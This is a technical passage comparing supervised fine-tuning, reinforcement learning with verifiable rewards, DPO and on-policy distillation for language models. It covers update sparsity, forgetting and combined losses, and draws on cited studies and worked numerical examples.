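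*Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), from the investment firm Bridgewater, shows that a small update doesn't require a sparse reward. The researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with verifiable rewards and no limit on update size. They then used this model as a teacher for a copy with a TinyLoRA adapter. The copy generated its own responses, and the teacher supplied a target at every token. After rounding, the adapter took up a few kilobytes.

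The purpose was to prove a minimum accuracy on new problems, which is easier when the update is too small to memorise the training set. The guaranteed accuracy was above the untrained model's measured accuracy in all four subject areas. Training the same small adapter directly on rewards, which are a sparser signal, lowered the guarantee by about 15% on average. The adapter size needed seems to depend on how much the model has to change, not only on how many bits the training signal contains.

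### Counting the weights that change

Other researchers have counted how many parameters change when training can update all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the parameters unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

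The percentages depend on the test for whether a weight has changed. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Most of these models are stored in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.001, neighbouring bfloat16 values are only 0.000008 apart, so a real change can fall below the threshold. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test that adjusts for the size of each weight in *The Path Not Taken*, and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT.

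Two studies measured DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The adjusted test found 53.8% of its weights unchanged, whereas *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.4% using the fixed threshold. *Sparsity Curse* also lists exceptions to the general pattern, including an SFT model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and a reinforcement learning model with 46.5%.

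The source of the responses seems to matter more than whether the trainer uses labels or rewards. The next table gives results from Mukherjee and colleagues. DPO trains directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without sampling during training.

| Training method | Responses | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on correct samples | The model's own | 91.2% |
| RAFT++ | The model's own, resampled | 69.4% |
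| DPO after SFT | Close to the model's own | 81.4% |
| Ordinary SFT | From elsewhere | 6.8% |
| DPO | From elsewhere | 7.7% |

SFT on the model's own successes changes few weights even though it has a target at every token. This is evidence against the idea that having only one reward per response directly causes sparse updates. The runs in the table also used different models and settings, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the data.

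One of those settings is the learning rate. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of parameters had a nonzero gradient at each step of GRPO, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same. The trainer keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds it to bfloat16 before each use. A change is visible after rounding only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.01, that is about 0.00004, while one step at a learning rate of 0.000003 moves the weight by about 0.000003. A visible change would therefore take about 13 steps in the same direction, or two steps at ten times the learning rate.

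Reinforcement learning usually needs a lower learning rate than SFT to stay stable, and in these experiments rates above about 0.000005 destabilised it. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) reports that plain gradient descent changes far fewer weights than AdamW, probably because AdamW enlarges the updates to weights with small gradients.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues agree that rounding hides many changes. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. But they argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because the 32-bit copy accumulates small changes until they become visible, so some weights must keep receiving larger or more consistent updates than others. In one layer, five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms changed many of the same weights. The overlap between pairs was 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance.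 *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) adopts the explanation that small steps, the structure of the starting model and rounding all contribute.

### Sparse changes and information

A sparse update can still be very large. Miahi and Belilovsky compressed the weights that changed in one training step of a 7-billion-parameter model to 140 megabytes, which is a hundredth of the full model's size but still more than a billion bits. A batch of 512 rollouts with pass/fail rewards supplies at most 512 bits about the task. The rest of the update reflects the model's parameters, the responses it sampled and the optimiser state carried over from earlier steps. A second trainer with the same software, starting state and samples could reproduce the whole update from the 512 rewards alone.

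Conversely, a dense update can contain little information. Before rounding, TinyLoRA's 13 numbers can change almost every entry of the matrices they adjust, but anyone with the original model and the fixed random numbers can reconstruct that update from 26 bytes.

The same distinction applies to rank. The rank of an observed update doesn't show how many directions the model needed, because a matrix with one useful direction and a little random noise has full rank. This is why Mukherjee and colleagues could find that the updates from full training had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, while Thinking Machines Lab matched full training at rank 1. Two updates can also change similar locations in different ways. Wu, Li and colleagues found that the updates of separately trained models were almost at right angles to each other, even when both models had learned mathematics from the same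 starting point.

Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models matched or outperformed the originals, scoring 72.2% against 69.8% on MATH-500 in one case. This shows that training the other weights was unnecessary, but not that anyone could have trained so few from the start, because the list of weights to update came from a completed run.

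An update can also change many weights without the model learning much. In *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025), discarding part of the gradient during training changed the SFT score by only 0.7 but the reinforcement learning score by 4.23, which suggests that much of the SFT update was redundant.

To test whether an adapter is too small, a trainer can run the same training at two ranks, with a suitable learning rate for each. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full training and varied little with rank. If the larger adapter keeps improving after the smaller one slows down, the smaller one probably lacks capacity. The percentage of changed weights doesn't show whether an adapter is too small, but it helps predict how much data the trainer must send to the machines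 that generate the rollouts.

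## Choosing, ordering and combining the two updates

Four questions settle most choices between SFT and reward-based training.

1. Do good reference responses exist, or can people or a stronger model write them? If so, begin with SFT, whose gradient is exact for each prompt and stays large where the model is wrong.
2. Is judging a response easier than writing one? If not, a reward adds little, because anyone able to build it could write references instead.
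3. What is the current pass rate? A model that almost never succeeds needs demonstrations or easier prompts before rewards can help. A model that almost always succeeds needs neither update.
4. How reliable is the reward? The answer determines how far the policy can safely move before people have to check its responses again.

The table applies them to three tasks.

| | Fixed output format | Helpful tone | Multi-step mathematics |
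|---|---|---|---|
| References | A program can generate them | People can write decent ones, but rarely the best | Textbooks or a stronger model can supply solutions |
| Judging or writing | Equally easy | Judging is easier | Judging is much easier if the answer is known |
| Pass rate after brief SFT | Usually near 1 | No clear pass mark, so look at the spread of scores | Varies widely between problems |
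| Reliability of the reward | High | Limited | High for the answer, lower for the reasoning |
| Choice | SFT alone | SFT, then direct preference optimisation or a short RLHF run | Brief SFT on varied solutions, then verifiable rewards |

If the model still breaks the format on some prompts after SFT, the program that tests the format can supply a verifiable reward. There is no such program for tone, so people should compare the tone of new and old responses throughout the run.

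### Why SFT usually comes first

Some models need SFT before reinforcement learning so that the checker can find an answer to score. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tried reinforcement learning directly on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, and every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses, and the checker couldn't extract an answer from them. SFT fixed the format, and reinforcement learning then worked. They note that DeepSeek succeeded without SFT on a different base model, so the need for SFT depends on what the model can already do.

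Too much SFT causes a different problem. Suppose a solution can continue in two equally good ways, but every reference solution uses the first. Once SFT has made the second very rare, most groups of rollouts don't include it, so the reward cannot reinforce it in those groups.

Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) tracked this over time in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, using a card game in which the model combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The table shows the success rates (%) under the changed rule.

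| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5 | 9.0 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.7 | 17.1 | 19.7 |

PPO recovered about three quarters of the performance Llama had lost during SFT and all of what Qwen had lost, but neither model beat its own early SFT checkpoint. When SFT had gone on too long, PPO could no longer recover the lost performance, which Chu and colleagues also found with a heavily overtrained checkpoint. Accuracy on the training rule kept rising throughout SFT, so a trainer who watches only that number will stop too late. A small test with altered instructions shows the problem earlier.

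More varied references also help. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model solve about 7,100 school mathematics problems in up to 64 different ways, using strategies such as working backwards. They fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions and then ran GRPO. On six benchmarks, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts was 2.3 to 6.6 percentage points higher than with GRPO alone, though the best number of solutions per problem differed between benchmarks.

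Their theory gives one reason. If a token already has a probability of 99%, the update from sampling it changes that probability by only about 0.0001 times the learning rate times the advantage. If two tokens have 50% each, the factor is 0.25. Rewards therefore do little to raise or lower a probability that SFT has pushed close to 100%.

### The evidence on generalisation

The slogan that SFT memorises and reinforcement learning generalises comes from Chu and colleagues. They used the same card game and a navigation task, each in a text version and an image version. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. They continued training from one SFT checkpoint with either SFT or PPO, using equal computation. These are the results under the changed rules, in per cent.

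| Task | Starting checkpoint | More SFT | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The collapse under SFT is much larger than the gain from PPO, which also depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the checker. In the text card game, PPO gained 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking but only 0.5 with one, using the same amount of computation.

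Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found out what the collapsed models were doing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on Sokoban, always with the actions "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the instructions renamed the actions 1 to 4, the model's success rate was zero. When the checker accepted the old words under the same new instructions, the model scored 93%. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the instruction naming the actions, which never changed during training.

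The remedy was to vary the instruction. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Training | Original puzzle | Numbered actions | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT on answers, varied instructions | 91 | 89 | 9 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied instructions | 100 | 98 | 40 |
| GRPO after 10 steps of SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 |

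Varied instructions solved the renaming problem, and written-out reasoning helped with harder puzzles. This is strong evidence that the data, not the supervised loss, caused the collapse. It is weaker evidence that SFT can replace reinforcement learning, because the reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. GRPO still performed best on one of the hardest tests, the card game with five cards, when the model was Llama.

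The same dependence appears in the largest comparison, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. GRPO raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse, but GRPO had used eight rollouts per problem. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as GRPO had produced, SFT nearly matched GRPO. With 138,000 responses, the full number of rollouts, it matched GRPO. SFT on a mix of 90% responses from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B beat GRPO.

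About 98,000 of those 138,000 responses had wrong final answers, but Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions still contain useful steps. Part of the benefit may also come from learning the answer format. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, a model fine-tuned on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%. That is far below what guessing would score, so the model probably wasn't stating its choice in the expected form.

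These experiments suggest that SFT generalises well from large, varied datasets that are close to what the model would write. A developer who already has such data can skip reinforcement learning, though in these studies reinforcement learning had produced much of the data.

### Forgetting, and which part of the update prevents it

Training on a new task can also damage abilities the model already had. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared the gain on a target task with the average drop on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests. SFT used correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the other two methods used verifiable rewards. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. A negative drop means an improvement.

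| Target task | SFT: gain, drop | REINFORCE: gain, drop | GRPO: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |

A lower learning rate reduced forgetting in SFT, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the target task.

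GRPO differs from SFT in two ways that could explain this. It trains on responses from the current model, and it gives wrong responses negative weights. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) separated the effects of these differences by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on science questions with all four combinations.

| | Correct responses only | Correct and wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
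| From the current model | REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| From elsewhere | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

SimPO is a loss that compares correct responses with wrong ones from a fixed dataset. Forgetting varied with the rows of the table, so it depended on the source of the responses and not on the negative weights. The REINFORCE results of Chen and colleagues support this, and they also found that in nearly every setting GRPO forgot little even without a KL penalty. The mathematics supports it too, because the baseline that creates the negative weights doesn't change the expected gradient on fresh samples.

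Shenfeld and colleagues explain the effect by how far the model moves. Suppose a model answers "Jupiter" 30% of the time, "The planet Jupiter" 10% of the time and wrongly otherwise. As an earlier section showed, following the exact reward gradient to a pass rate of 99% raises the short answer to 95%. The KL divergence from the starting model is then about 1.0. SFT that raises only the longer answer to 99% gives a divergence of about 2.2. The smallest possible divergence at a 99% pass rate is 0.86, reached by keeping the two correct answers in their original 3:1 ratio. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients reach this minimum under idealised conditions, but in this example ordinary gradient steps only come close.

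In their experiments, the KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting for a small image classifier and 71% for language models. They also built labels that let the classifier reach full accuracy with the smallest possible KL divergence, and SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues report that KL divergence doesn't always track forgetting in their setting, so it is a useful warning sign but can't replace tests of the old abilities.

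SFT can get much of the same protection against forgetting by using fresher data. Chen and colleagues found that training on correct responses sampled once from the starting model still caused severe forgetting, while resampling at the start of each epoch nearly removed it. *TMS* (2026) also reduces forgetting without a reward by keeping the training responses close to what the current model would produce. Changing the subject matter of the data is less dependable. When *CapTrack* (2026) replaced legal training data with general instructions, some abilities held up better and others worse.

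Most of this evidence comes from training with verifiable rewards. RLHF can also cause forgetting, and Ouyang and colleagues mixed gradients from pretraining text into the last stage of InstructGPT's training to limit the drop in performance on public benchmarks.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from the same human comparisons as RLHF but needs no reward model and no sampling during training. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, π* = π_ref exp(r/β) / Z. Solving for the reward gives

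r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

So any policy implies a reward. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the unknown Z(x) cancels. The loss on a comparison is −log σ(m), where

m = β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) )

and y_w is the preferred response. Gradient descent moves the parameters along

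β σ(−m) [ ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x) ]

This update adds the score vector of the preferred response and subtracts that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 when training starts from the reference model and shrinks as the policy comes to favour the preferred response.

Suppose an annotator prefers "Jupiter" to "Saturn" on the planet question and β is 0.1. DPO's first update on the logits is then 0.05 × (1, −1, 0, 0). The model's probabilities cancel, so the update would be the same if Jupiter started at 0.1% instead of 10%. DPO therefore avoids both the sampling noise and the vanishing gradient of reward-based training.

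However, DPO learns only from the pairs in the dataset. If the policy drifts towards a response that no pair contains, nothing corrects it, whereas RLHF would sample that response and score it. The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses. For long responses that share parameters, the loss can fall while both become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The result in the table above for SimPO, a close relative of DPO, suggests that training on fixed pairs gives little protection against forgetting. Collecting new comparisons on the current model's responses reduces these problems but requires sampling again.

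### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation takes the opposite parts: the responses come from the model in training, and the feedback arrives at every token. A stronger teacher model reads each sampled response and gives token t the score

log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) − log π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

The score is positive where the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. Its average is the negative of the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so maximising this average moves the student's distribution closer to the teacher's on text the student generates.

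If the teacher gives Jupiter, Saturn, Neptune and Mars probabilities of 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, a sampled "Saturn" scores log(0.05/0.6) = −2.5 and a sampled "Jupiter" scores 2.2. The expected gradient is (0.40, −0.40, −0.02, 0.02), which pushes Jupiter over four times as hard as the 0/1 reward did but less than half as hard as SFT. The push still shrinks if the student almost never samples "Jupiter", so it also helps to run SFT before this method.

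In its 2025 technical report on Qwen3, the Qwen team compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. Both started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on a teacher model's written responses and scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. The tenfold difference in GPU-hours does not include the compute used to train the teacher, and a student trained only to imitate its teacher is unlikely to surpass it. On-policy distillation suits a developer who already has a strong model and wants a smaller one.

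Ming, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *One-Token Rollout*, try to get a similar benefit from ordinary references. At each position in the reference, the model samples 256 candidate tokens. A candidate receives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference token and −0.1 otherwise. The method beat SFT on the mathematics average for all five models tested, by 1.2 to 8.6 points. They attribute the gain to the use of the model's own samples. However, the constant −0.1 acts as a baseline, so without their raised sampling temperature the expected update would be exactly 1.1 p ∇log p, where p is the model's probability for the reference token. This is 1.1 times the Dynamic Fine-Tuning update, which can be computed without sampling. The text before each position also still comes from the reference, so the model is never trained to recover from its own mistakes.

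### Adding the two gradients

A joint loss uses both signals in the same training run:

L = α L_RL + μ L_SFT

Lv and colleagues use a single objective for both methods and conclude from it that the two gradients have no intrinsic conflict. But the terms of a single objective can still have conflicting gradients.

For example, the faulty reward model that overrated "Saturn" gave an expected gradient of (0.014, 0.204, −0.132, −0.086), and the supervised gradient is (0.9, −0.6, −0.2, −0.1). Their cosine similarity is −0.26, so a small step along either one makes the other objective worse. With α = 1, a joint step improves both objectives if μ is between about 0.06 and 0.89. Below that range the model becomes less likely to give the reference answer, and above it the expected reward falls. If the conflict persists, training settles where the two weighted gradients cancel, a point that is not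 optimal for either objective.

Here the conflict is useful because the label is right and the reward is wrong. But the two gradients can also conflict when the label and the reward are both right. For example, suppose the model that has learned to answer "Jupiter" 95% of the time and "The planet Jupiter" 4% of the time is also given SFT on the longer answer. The cosine is now −0.46, and the supervised gradient is about 100 times as long as the reward gradient. Even with a small μ, most of the update would train the model to rephrase a correct answer.

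Lv and colleagues' own method, Hybrid Post-Training, largely avoids this by switching between the losses. It samples eight responses to each prompt. For Qwen models, it uses SFT on the reference if all eight are wrong and reinforcement learning otherwise. The reward gradient is zero when all eight are wrong, so the two updates can't conflict on the same prompt, though updates for different prompts can still interfere through shared parameters. For a weaker Llama model, the method also uses SFT when only one or two responses are correct.

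These are average scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks and two benchmarks outside mathematics.

| Method | Mathematics | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.5 | 46.4 |
| GRPO | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.5 | 49.3 |
| Hybrid Post-Training | 52.7 | 62.3 |

A full SFT stage before GRPO raised the mathematics score but lowered the score outside mathematics by 9.5 points compared with GRPO alone, which fits the evidence on overlong SFT. Using demonstrations only on problems the model failed to solve itself improved both scores.

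The switch needs a reference for every prompt that the model might fail, and a pass mark to define failure. Without a pass mark, as in RLHF, a trainer can compute the two gradients separately on the same batch every few hundred steps and record their lengths and the cosine between them. This takes enough rollouts, because noise pulls the cosine towards zero. If the cosine is clearly negative, the trainer can read the prompts responsible to see whether the references or the reward are wrong, or whether the reward is just higher for wording that differs from the references. In the last case, the trainer can lower μ or replace the references with correct responses from the current model.
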